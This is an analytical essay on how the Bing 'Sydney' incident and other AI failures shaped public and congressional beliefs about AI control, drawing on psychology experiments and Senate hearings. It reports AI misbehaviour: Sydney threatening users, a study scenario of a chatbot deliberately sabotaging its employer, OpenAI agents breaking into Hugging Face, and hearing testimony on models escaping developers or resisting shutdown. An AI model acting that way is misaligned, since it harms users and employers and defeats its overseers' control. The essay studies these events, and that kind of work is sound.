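Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people do this because they know a great deal about human beings and use that knowledge to make sense of other things, especially things with a human trait. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*. The 2007 paper also gives two motives: a wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, and a wish for company.

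Sydney had a name, wrote in the first person and talked with Roose for two hours. The wish for company probably mattered little to people who only read the transcript, but the wish to predict what the chatbot would do may have mattered a lot. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the researchers who proposed the theory, calls this wish to predict a major determinant of anthropomorphism. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, concluded that unpredictability makes people anthropomorphise more. Microsoft's chief technology officer could not say why the chatbot had declared its love. The idea that it "wants to be free" at least gives readers an explanation, and seems to help them predict what it will do next.

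When a chatbot behaves as expected, people have little reason to look for a mind behind its words. They are most likely to see intentions in it when it writes something its developer failed to predict, which makes incidents an awkward basis for judging whether AI can be controlled.

People can respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. Chicago Booth describes research in which thinking about objects activated the same parts of the brain as working out other people's thoughts. This fits the reaction of the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, who was unsettled although he knew Sydney could not feel anything. But neither his reaction nor the brain activity shows whether someone thinks Microsoft could switch Sydney off.

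The impression that a chatbot is humanlike may still affect beliefs about control. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, note that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people hold it accountable for its actions. A reader who blames Sydney has less reason to ask how Microsoft tested it. People also tend to expect someone of bad character to behave worse when given more power. They have much less reason to expect this of a search engine that goes wrong in long conversations.

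### Why the transcript was easy to remember

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appeared first twice as often as third. This is probably because words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, such as "make".

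The shortcut usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when an example is memorable for some reason other than being common. People remembered Sydney's declarations of love because they were strange, but had little reason to remember a chat in which Bing found someone a recipe.

Tversky and Kahneman also imagine a clinician who wonders whether a patient will attempt suicide and can think of only one earlier case. The clinician's estimate may then depend mainly on how similar the two patients are. Someone who wonders whether companies can control AI might likewise think only of Sydney. Their answer would then depend on how closely they expect future systems to resemble it, and it is easier to imagine a more powerful version of a machine with secret wishes than of a search engine with a fault.

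If a clinician estimating a depressed patient's risk of suicide recalls only patients who attempted it, the estimate leaves out the many who didn't. People make the same mistake about Sydney if they forget its ordinary conversations, which were far more numerous.

To many people, losing control of a powerful AI system seems to have no useful precedent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the likelihood of such an event by how easily they can construct a convincing story that leads to it. Roose's transcript, which mentions viruses and nuclear codes, supplies much of the material for such a story. A compelling story can also make other outcomes harder to imagine. People can easily overlook that this episode ended undramatically, with Microsoft shortening the conversations.

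The experiments support only part of this account. They tested judgements that researchers could check, such as how common a letter is or how many committees one can form from ten people. Tversky and Kahneman supported their claim about dramatic events by appealing to readers' experience of seeing an overturned car by the road or a film about accidental nuclear war. They also called the rise in perceived danger after seeing the car "temporary". Their paper therefore gives good reason to expect a brief rise in worry after reading about Sydney, but weaker reason to expect a lasting change in beliefs about AI.

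### Why a harmless conversation could seem serious

Nobody was physically hurt in Roose's conversation, and availability doesn't explain why anyone would treat it as grave. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) helps explain that reaction. Slovic found that people judge hazards by much more than the expected number of deaths. Their judgments also depend on dread, which is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and on how new and poorly understood a hazard seems.

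A signal event is an accident that matters less for its direct harm than for what people think it reveals about a technology. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) contrasts a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. The reactor accident may alarm a whole country if it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the reactor and that worse could follow.

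The Sydney incident was closer to the reactor case, because conversational search was only a week old and even Microsoft's chief technology officer admitted that he could not fully explain the chatbot's behavior. An engineer would consider that an ordinary remark about language models, but a reader who has just seen the transcript may take it to mean that the people in charge are not in control.

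Alarm about one product can also spread to others. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Kasperson and colleagues report that French producers of the same cheese at first welcomed the recall, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%. They also suggest that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

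Applying a belief about one AI system to others is called spillover, and it can be reasonable. If buyers can't tell which cheese producers have a hygiene problem, they have some reason to avoid them all. Chatbots from different companies share training methods, and Sydney and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's models, so Sydney's behavior is some evidence about other chatbots' output. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, which include chess programs and factory robots.

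### How retelling made the story bigger

Kasperson and colleagues describe the people and organisations that pass on news of a danger as amplification stations. They include scientists, journalists, activists, government agencies and friends. Each drops some parts of the message, stresses or adds others, and passes on the result. The process can also make a danger seem smaller, as happens with indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

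Four features of information affect how people react to it: how much there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images bring to mind. The coverage of Sydney had all four. Many outlets covered the chatbot within days, and specialists disagreed about how much it mattered. The New York Times headline about the chatbot wanting to be alive and the phrase "warning shot" in TIME added drama.

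Images of rogue machines were already familiar. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 American survey in which people described AI in their own words. Some described it as a Pandora's box, a technology with catastrophic or uncontrollable effects. Others saw it as a source of progress, a theme that was more common than Pandora's box in news coverage at the time (55% to 33%). In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, support for AI was lowest among people who received a Pandora's box message with menacing images of film AIs, such as Skynet and Ultron. The message and the images seem to have reinforced each other. A news story about Sydney could have had a similar effect on readers who remembered those films.

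Microsoft's explanation about long conversations, and the limits it imposed, should have calmed people, but reassurance may not undo a fright. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

Retelling a story can also lead to more retelling. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, define an availability cascade as a process in which people express a belief, and others find it more plausible because they hear it more often, then express it too. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical waste dump. A resident who heard that three friends thought the dump was causing cancer might believe it, reasoning that all three were unlikely to be wrong. But one of them might have had doubts and kept quiet to avoid seeming callous, and the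 resident would then have mistaken that friend for a believer.

Both motives could have influenced people in February 2023. Mowshowitz wrote that a bunch of people were newly "freaking out", and some of his readers may have treated that alarm as further evidence about the chatbot. Ten articles about Roose's conversation can likewise feel like ten pieces of evidence, even though they describe one event. But von Hagen, Lazar and O'Brien had separate bad experiences, so the story was never based on a single transcript.

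It is harder to say whether anyone exaggerated or hid their views to protect their reputation. Commentators may have worried about looking complacent if they dismissed the affair, or gullible if they admitted they were frightened. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people matched the lengths of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers. Kuran and Sunstein report that a third of the participants gave wrong answers when the others were unanimous, but less than one percent did when a single person disagreed with the group. Coverage of Sydney was never unanimous, which makes strong pressure to agree less likely.

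Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They use the term for people with selfish or altruistic motives, and they think such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. Marcus and Rempel Garner fit the description because they opened their case for a pause with Sydney. A lobbyist who used a silly AI scare to argue against regulation would also fit.

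A cascade needs an audience that is ready to be alarmed, and it can stay within one group. If there was a cascade after Sydney, it was probably confined to journalists and people who followed AI closely. They discussed Sydney intensely, but there is little sign that it alarmed the wider public.

### Does vividness persuade people?

It is doubtful that a gripping transcript changes more minds than a dull report, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on the question and found that vivid presentation often persuaded people no more than plain presentation did. Someone can remember Sydney for years as a funny story without changing their beliefs about AI.

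The objection is serious for the availability account, which depends on memorable examples having an outsized effect on judgement. It is less serious for the idea of a cascade, because people may follow what others seem to believe even when the evidence is dull.

Vividness can also influence beliefs by affecting which incidents people hear about. An experimenter can give every participant something to read, but a newspaper has to compete for attention. Deepa Gupta's forum complaint described similar behaviour three months before Roose's column, and almost nobody noticed it. The column appeared in a famous newspaper, so vividness alone may not explain the difference. But a chatbot's declaration of love was surely easier to put on a front page than a complaint about rude replies. The transcript could have reached far more people even if it was no more persuasive to each of them.

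A transcript also contains information that a summary leaves out. "The model may produce hostile or romantic text in long conversations" is accurate, but it does not show how fluent the text was or how the chatbot returned to its theme after Roose asked about a rake. A reader who found the transcript more alarming than the summary might be responding to those details. A fair test of whether vividness changes beliefs would have to give the same facts to readers of the vivid and plain versions.

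### Can it be reasonable to learn from one memorable failure?

In February 2023 nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could look up how often the new Bing threatened its users, so a striking example was some of the best evidence available. It could refute a claim that the safeguards would always prevent such behaviour, though it could not show how common the behaviour was. Kuran and Sunstein similarly argue that it is not irrational for people who know little about a subject to follow other people's opinions, even though the result may be a widespread false belief.

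Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is a "true" risk which the public distorts. They argue that public reactions can correct experts who count only deaths and damage. They have a point about consequences, since lost trust matters even when nobody is hurt. But their argument does not apply to control, because people's feelings did not affect whether Microsoft's engineers could shorten Sydney's conversations.

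Focusing on one danger can also leave people less alert to others. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, argues that every precaution creates new hazards, and that some risks stand out because examples come easily to mind, whatever the risks' actual size. Someone whose idea of dangerous AI comes from Sydney may watch for threats and declarations of love but trust a polite chatbot that is wrong.

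### How could researchers check?

Each of these theories has consequences that a survey or experiment could look for.

| Mechanism | What researchers should find if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Availability | Worry rises after an incident, fades over the following weeks, and returns when something reminds people of it |
| Signal events | A new kind of failure alarms people more than a repeat of a familiar one, and makes them warier of other companies' systems |
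| Social amplification | Worry follows the amount and tone of coverage more closely than the harm done, and rises most among people who do not use chatbots |
| Availability cascades | People become more worried when they learn that others are, even if they learn nothing new about the chatbot |
| Anthropomorphism | People see more intention in the same failure when the chatbot writes as "I" or its behaviour is hard to predict |

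It would be hard to tell from national polls whether Sydney's effect on beliefs faded, because people soon had GPT-4 to worry about too. Researchers could remind a random half of their respondents about Sydney before asking everyone how likely people are to lose control of AI. If the reminder raised the estimates, and the difference between the groups was gone when they were asked again a month later, availability (how easily an example comes to mind) would be a good explanation.

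The prediction about people who do not use chatbots is plausible because they have no ordinary conversations of their own to compare with the news. Kasperson and colleagues give driving as an example of a risky activity that feels safer with experience. But research on familiarity with AI is mixed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier. In the paper's own survey, 119 academic experts on AI saw lower risks than 1,110 members of the public did, but experts differ from other people in many ways besides familiarity. People may also avoid chatbots because they already distrust them, so researchers would need to compare how much worry changes among users and non-users, rather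 than how worried each group is.

People's own conversations with chatbots would still matter. Kasperson and colleagues point out that direct experience of a flood or a tornado usually makes people more afraid. A user like Gupta might well have believed Roose's column more readily than someone who had only asked Bing for recipes.

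## What do experiments show about learning from one AI failure?

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of reading about a failure. But most experiments so far use scenarios set in benefit offices and workplaces, and none uses a chatbot that declares its love to a journalist.

### Does one failure make people expect another?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In one study, people read an article adapted from a real report in The Verge about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm,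 or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to get the calculations wrong.

People who had read about an algorithm's failure expected more mistakes from the next algorithm than the others expected from the next person. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, and they found it with several kinds of failure and several groups of people. The ratings run from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely to fail):

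| Failure in the story, and participants | Next algorithm | Next person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud charges, 202 people with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Consumer complaints, 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 |

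The gaps are modest, between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation. For the smallest gap, if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would expect more mistakes about 60% of the time.

The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. In the study on unemployment benefits, participants rated the similarity of the algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of the people doing it at 4.46. Those who scored well on a 16-question quiz about AI showed the effect as much as those who scored badly. But when participants in another study were told that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common, expectations that the next algorithm would fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person. This supports the explanation, although the message was close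 to an instruction not to generalise, and some participants may simply have followed it.

A more serious problem is that the studies had no comparison group that read about an AI that worked properly, or that read nothing about AI. They therefore show that people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the story changed their expectations. Some participants may have distrusted algorithms before reading it. Longoni and colleagues reply that a general distrust would have persisted after participants read the message about contractors, and it did not.

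That answer is fair for the benefits studies but weaker for a study about police departments that monitor child abuse. After reading about a failure in one department, participants rated their trust in another at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Many people would prefer a person for that job even if no algorithm had ever failed at it.

### Does one bad chatbot make all AIs look bad?

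*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a harmless story for comparison. In the first study, 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues were blamed for the resulting delays. In the harmless version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and everyone got on with their work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do so.

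The second study, with 684 people, used almost the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. It also asked about much larger groups, namely all AIs and all humans. These are the average ratings of each group's readiness to act immorally, from 1 to 7:

| Group | After the harmless story | After the harmful story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
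| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether the assistants were humans or chatbots. The damage was somewhat larger for chatbots, but chance could explain the difference. When the assistant was called Ezal, the damage spread from an AI to AIs in general, but not from a human to humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

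The ratings could also be the result of careful reasoning. Even after the harmful story, people thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. They already knew about murderers and fraudsters, so they could learn little about humanity from one dishonest office assistant. They knew far less about AIs, so one bad example could reasonably change their views more. Manoli and colleagues similarly speculate that people lack the experience to have stable moral views of AIs. If so, the spillover should shrink as people get used to chatbots, but the studies cannot show whether it does.

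The second study also differed from the first in that the assistant had a name, the groups were broader, and everyone rated both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have protected humanity's reputation. Manoli and colleagues also excluded nearly a fifth of the people they recruited, mostly for incomplete answers or failed attention or comprehension checks. Those who remained probably read the story more carefully than most people read the news.

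Participants learned from the story, as a fact, that the chatbot had sabotaged its employer on purpose, while readers of Roose's column had to decide for themselves whether there was any purpose behind Sydney's text. This difference matters for any comparison between the two cases.

### When do people learn too much from a failure?

Generalising from one AI system to another makes more sense when the systems are closely related chatbots, such as Sydney and ChatGPT. Longoni and colleagues think it was probably a mistake in their studies, because government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately.

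People may still misjudge what kind of failure they are looking at. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the summary of a series of experiments in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They concluded too much about an AI's general ability when it failed at something easy or succeeded at something difficult. In a field experiment, users of an AI that gave parenting advice drew strong conclusions from unhelpful answers that were less like human ones.

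Sydney's insistence that the year was still 2022 is a good example of AI failing at something people find easy. We would doubt almost everything said by an adult who did not know what year it was. But a language model can make that mistake because of the dates in its training text and still summarise an article well. Judging AI as we would judge a person can also make it look too safe, since a chatbot that passes a law exam may seem more dependable than it is.

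An ordinary conversation with a chatbot seems to change people's wider views of AI less than a story about a failure does. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues) describes an experiment from April 2023, two months after the Sydney affair, in which some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. As the title indicates, the conversation affected narrower feelings but not feelings about AI as a whole. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, which found that using generative AI made people more positive about it and did not make them feel more at risk.

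Neither experiment directly tests transference, because neither was designed to show people a chatbot going wrong. But both fit the idea that an incident alarms people who only read about it more than it alarms regular users.

### How much do tone and detail matter?

People generally become more worried about AI after reading an article that stresses its dangers, and less worried after reading about its benefits. It is harder to find out which part of an article causes the change.

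In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 members of an American survey panel short excerpts from real news about either AI advances or other scientific advances in language, medicine and dating. People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine, where the AI excerpt described an algorithm for detecting cervical cancer, and largest in dating, where it described romances with chatbots such as Replika.

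That last result may not apply to Sydney's declarations of love. The comparison group read about different discoveries, not the same ones without the AI, so part of the gap may come from what people think of falling in love with software. All the excerpts also described progress rather than failure.

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or no article. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. It increased the share who called the risk of an existential catastrophe extremely high from 2% to 9%, and its readers were a third as likely to call the risk extremely low as people who read nothing.

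All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers found it more credible than the frightening one, and it persuaded more of them that regulation could work. The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development. Three other experiments with 10,800 participants, described by Neuroscience News, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

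Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. She used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could have produced the results.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, is closer to the chatbot incidents because most of its stories came from news reports. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or another danger. Half of the stories followed a single victim and half gave statistics. Concern about AI rose after every story, and rose more after those with a single victim.

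This only partly answers the old doubt about whether vivid stories persuade people more than dull ones, because a victim's story and a table of victims also contain different facts. It is also unclear whether vividness explains the result. The post says that readers found the individual stories more vivid, but another copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* has a line that says the opposite. And everyone read about some harm, so part of the general rise in concern could come from asking people the same question twice about a subject the researchers plainly thought was worrying.

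The most compelling story in Ward's study was an invented one about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. A made-up event can therefore alarm people more than a real one. That result does not fit well with a market research company's finding from the summer of 2026.

### What did people make of a real break-in?

Engagious tests political and commercial messages. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows how they react to each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

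The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. According to its summary, risks that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed real, to conservatives as well. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

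It makes sense that the break-in would persuade people whom the executives' warning did not. A sceptic could suspect the executives of advertising how powerful their products were, but the break-in had already happened, which made the danger less hypothetical.

Still, the comparison is only suggestive. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, so the July and August groups may have differed from the start. Its summary omits the groups' sizes and scores. Focus groups are usually small, and one persuasive person can influence the rest.

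The script had changed in other ways too. Engagious replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Participants may therefore have been more sympathetic by the time they heard about the break-in. When they later mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they were partly responding to the script's reference to Hollywood.

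Engagious was also looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. The script that told participants about escape, hacking and deception was written to persuade them. The opposing script promised miracles in health and food production, and few participants believed it. Someone who wanted to defend the industry might have written a better one, perhaps by pointing out what limited the attack.

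Even if the story changed people's minds about catastrophe, it may have had little effect on their views about policy. In the July round, people already supported all six measures that Engagious tested, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, describe an experiment with a better design for this question, which randomly varied both the content of a message about AI and who delivered it. Applied to the break-in, this design would show whether conservatives had objected to the idea of catastrophe or only to hearing about it from Musk, Altman and Amodei.

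### What carries over to Sydney and Grok?

None of these studies measured beliefs about whether anyone could have stopped the AI. Longoni and colleagues came closest to measuring beliefs about output control by asking whether another system would make mistakes. But someone can expect every chatbot to say dreadful things eventually and still expect engineers to switch it off the same day. Manoli and colleagues measured immorality, which is even further from control.

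*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that measured how threatened people felt by AI and whether they wanted to ban advanced forms of it. The experiment varied the autonomy of a hypothetical assistant called Corion, not whether the assistant had failed. Feeling threatened by AI is also different from believing it can't be controlled, because people can feel threatened by an AI that its owner controls perfectly if they don't trust the owner.

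Most of the stories also stop at the failure, whereas Microsoft shortened Sydney's conversations within days. One result suggests that what happens after the failure matters. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the next algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. Their expectation of error was 4.30, compared with 5.39 among those told that the algorithm would decide alone. It is sensible to expect fewer mistakes when somebody checks the work, but the participants had no evidence that the checking was any good. A company might therefore be able to calm people by mentioning human oversight that does very little.

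Whom people blame could also matter. In another of the 13 studies, with 299 participants, the mistake came from an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected the next algorithm to fail (5.14) more than the next brand (4.21), and they mostly thought people had caused the brand's mistake. This suggests that readers who blame "the AI" for Grok's posts should trust all chatbots less, while those who blame Elon Musk should think no worse of another company's chatbot. Coverage of Sydney often blamed the chatbot itself, so on this reasoning Sydney would have harmed AI's general reputation more than Grok did. That is a guess based on a study about unemployment benefits, but researchers could test it with the real headlines.

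Another limitation is that participants typically answered within minutes of reading about the failure. They also read about it only once, and without friends or commentators telling them what it meant. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one failure can change what people expect of other AIs soon afterward, but much weaker evidence about what the same people believed months later.

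## How did the US Congress use the incidents?

Congressional records show which incidents lawmakers thought worth citing and what they wanted to do about them. Experiments can show how one failure changes what people expect of the next AI system, but these records are weak evidence that an incident changed anyone's mind, because a senator who already wants a law will look for examples that support it. Still, lawmakers pick examples to persuade colleagues and voters, so their choices show what they thought each incident could prove.

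### A letter about children

On 21 March 2023, less than five weeks after Roose's column about Sydney, Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Snap. He cited three press reports on Bing's chatbot (Senator Bennet's office, 2023): Roose's column for its declaration of love, The Verge for its claim about spying on developers through their webcams, and TIME for its threats against a professor.

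Bennet's letter was about children, although none of these conversations involved a child. His main example was My AI, the chatbot Snap had added to Snapchat, which almost 60 percent of American teenagers use. When researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, My AI suggested how she could lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Researchers also got it to explain how a child could cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers.

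Bennet used Sydney to show that the problem was not limited to Snap. He argued that chatbots carry risks for everyone, but that young people are more impressionable and worse at telling fact from fiction. Many were also already struggling. In 2021, 57 percent of teenage girls had felt persistently sad or hopeless. On this reasoning, a chatbot that abuses adults is a reason to worry about the chatbots companies are giving to children.

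That is a sensible inference about output control, but all of Bennet's examples involved OpenAI's models. My AI and Bing's chatbot both ran on them, and his one other example was GPT-3, which had urged a research account to commit suicide. He gave no example of a misbehaving chatbot from Google or Meta, which were also among his recipients.

Bennet asked the companies to tell him by 28 April what safety features they had for young users, whether they had assessed the harms to those users before release, what they did with young users' data and how many staff worked on safe deployment. He also asked a question not limited to children, about how the companies audited the models behind their public chatbots and whether the public could see the results. He did not ask whether a company could restrict or switch off a chatbot that misbehaved, or mention that Microsoft had restricted Sydney a month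 earlier.

### Who mentioned Sydney in May 2023?

Eight weeks later a Senate subcommittee held the first of three hearings that year on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the official transcript as *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

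All three witnesses talked about control, but they meant different things by it. Marcus compared current AI systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". He had just described Auto-GPT, which let a language model act on the internet, and he was worried about unpredictable consequences. Altman, answering a question about jobs, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", arguing that people have a great deal of control over how they use it. Montgomery said that AI systems were "within our control today" while arguing for regulating particular uses without halting innovation.

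Neither Altman's remark nor Montgomery's addresses Marcus's point, because a user can decide exactly how to use a tool even if its maker can't predict what it will produce.

Speakers used a wide range of examples, and some senators made their own by trying out ChatGPT:

| Speaker | Example | What it was meant to show | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | A clone of his own voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT | How easily someone could fake a senator's views | Testing, disclosure and liability |
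| Amy Klobuchar | ChatGPT sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street | The danger of false information about elections | A plan from OpenAI |
| Marsha Blackburn | ChatGPT wrote a song in the style of Garth Brooks | Companies use artists' work without paying | Consent and payment for artists |
| Marcus | A chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment | Unreliable systems undermine trust in evidence | Independent scientists testing systems before release |
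| Marcus | A language model seemed to have played a part in a suicide | Bad medical advice can kill | Tight rules on medical and psychiatric advice |
| Marcus | Auto-GPT | Automation creates new security risks | An outside agency to check for them before release |

Only Marcus named Sydney or Tay, and he did so near the end of a hearing that lasted almost three hours. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, had asked whether he worried that a few companies might control the field. Marcus replied that he had "radically changed the shape of" his own life because of Microsoft's release of Sydney. He had expected Sydney to make things up, and had predicted in an essay that GPT-4 would too. He had also seen Microsoft withdraw Tay, and Meta withdraw its model Galactica, after they had problems. When Sydney had problems too, he thought Microsoft should have withdrawn it temporarily, but the company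 did not. In mid-February he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy.

Marcus's sworn testimony is one of the clearest statements that a chatbot incident changed what someone did. But it changed his view of companies, because Microsoft's response surprised him, while Sydney's faults were roughly what he expected from the technology. He added that even if OpenAI had good values, other people could buy such a company and do what they liked with it.

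Marcus did not mention that Microsoft had put limits on conversations within days. He could reasonably have called the limits inadequate, but omitting them suggests that Microsoft did nothing. No senator corrected him or asked about Sydney. Booker next asked Altman about corporate power.

Marcus's strongest demand in response to Sydney in February, a pause in releasing such systems widely, got little support. Hawley asked all three witnesses about the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Marcus said he had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to stop companies from releasing systems to something like 100 million people without an outside review. He would have allowed releases to a million people or even 10 million, so that problems came to light sooner. The new Bing reached about a million people in its first two weeks, so its launch was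 small enough to go ahead by that standard. Its testers also found the problem, which is what he wanted a small release to achieve.

Senators were more interested in licences and lawsuits. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pointed out that anyone hurt by a faulty ladder can sue its maker, and that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Altman agreed that an agency should license powerful models and be able to revoke the licence. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, followed by monitoring and, if necessary, recalls. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators.

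Hawley distrusted agencies, which he said usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of being sued is powerful in itself. Hawley and Graham both treated AI as a product that might be defective. On that view, the questions are whether a chatbot hurt someone and whether its maker should have prevented it, and nobody needs to settle whether the chatbot has aims of its own.

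Loss of control hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry could do "significant harm to the world", but did not say how. Later he suggested testing whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Near the end Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

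### How did senators argue about loss of control?

Speakers at the second hearing, on 25 July 2023, talked much more about machines that nobody can stop, but none of them mentioned Tay or Bing's chatbot, Sydney. The transcript is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Blumenthal began by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" held people's attention. He connected those fears with his own demonstration in May, when the cloned voice had frightened many people who heard it. He then said that the written testimony of that day's witnesses reinforced the nightmares. The witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

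Blumenthal wanted a new agency that would both make rules and fund research into defences against dangers such as an AI system that resists being turned off, or one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. He based this on what experts expected future systems to do, and no chatbot had done anything of the kind.

The witnesses argued from the progress of AI and from how little anyone understands it. Bengio cited the leap made by systems like ChatGPT, which had shortened his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He listed four things that determine how dangerous a system is:

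- who has access to it
- whether it acts as its developers intended
- how intelligent it is
- how much it can affect, directly or through people

This list helps explain why Sydney was of so little use to Bengio. Sydney failed to act as Microsoft intended, but it could affect the world only through what it wrote. Bengio was worried about more intelligent systems with more power to act. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, though he didn't explain the calculation to the senators.

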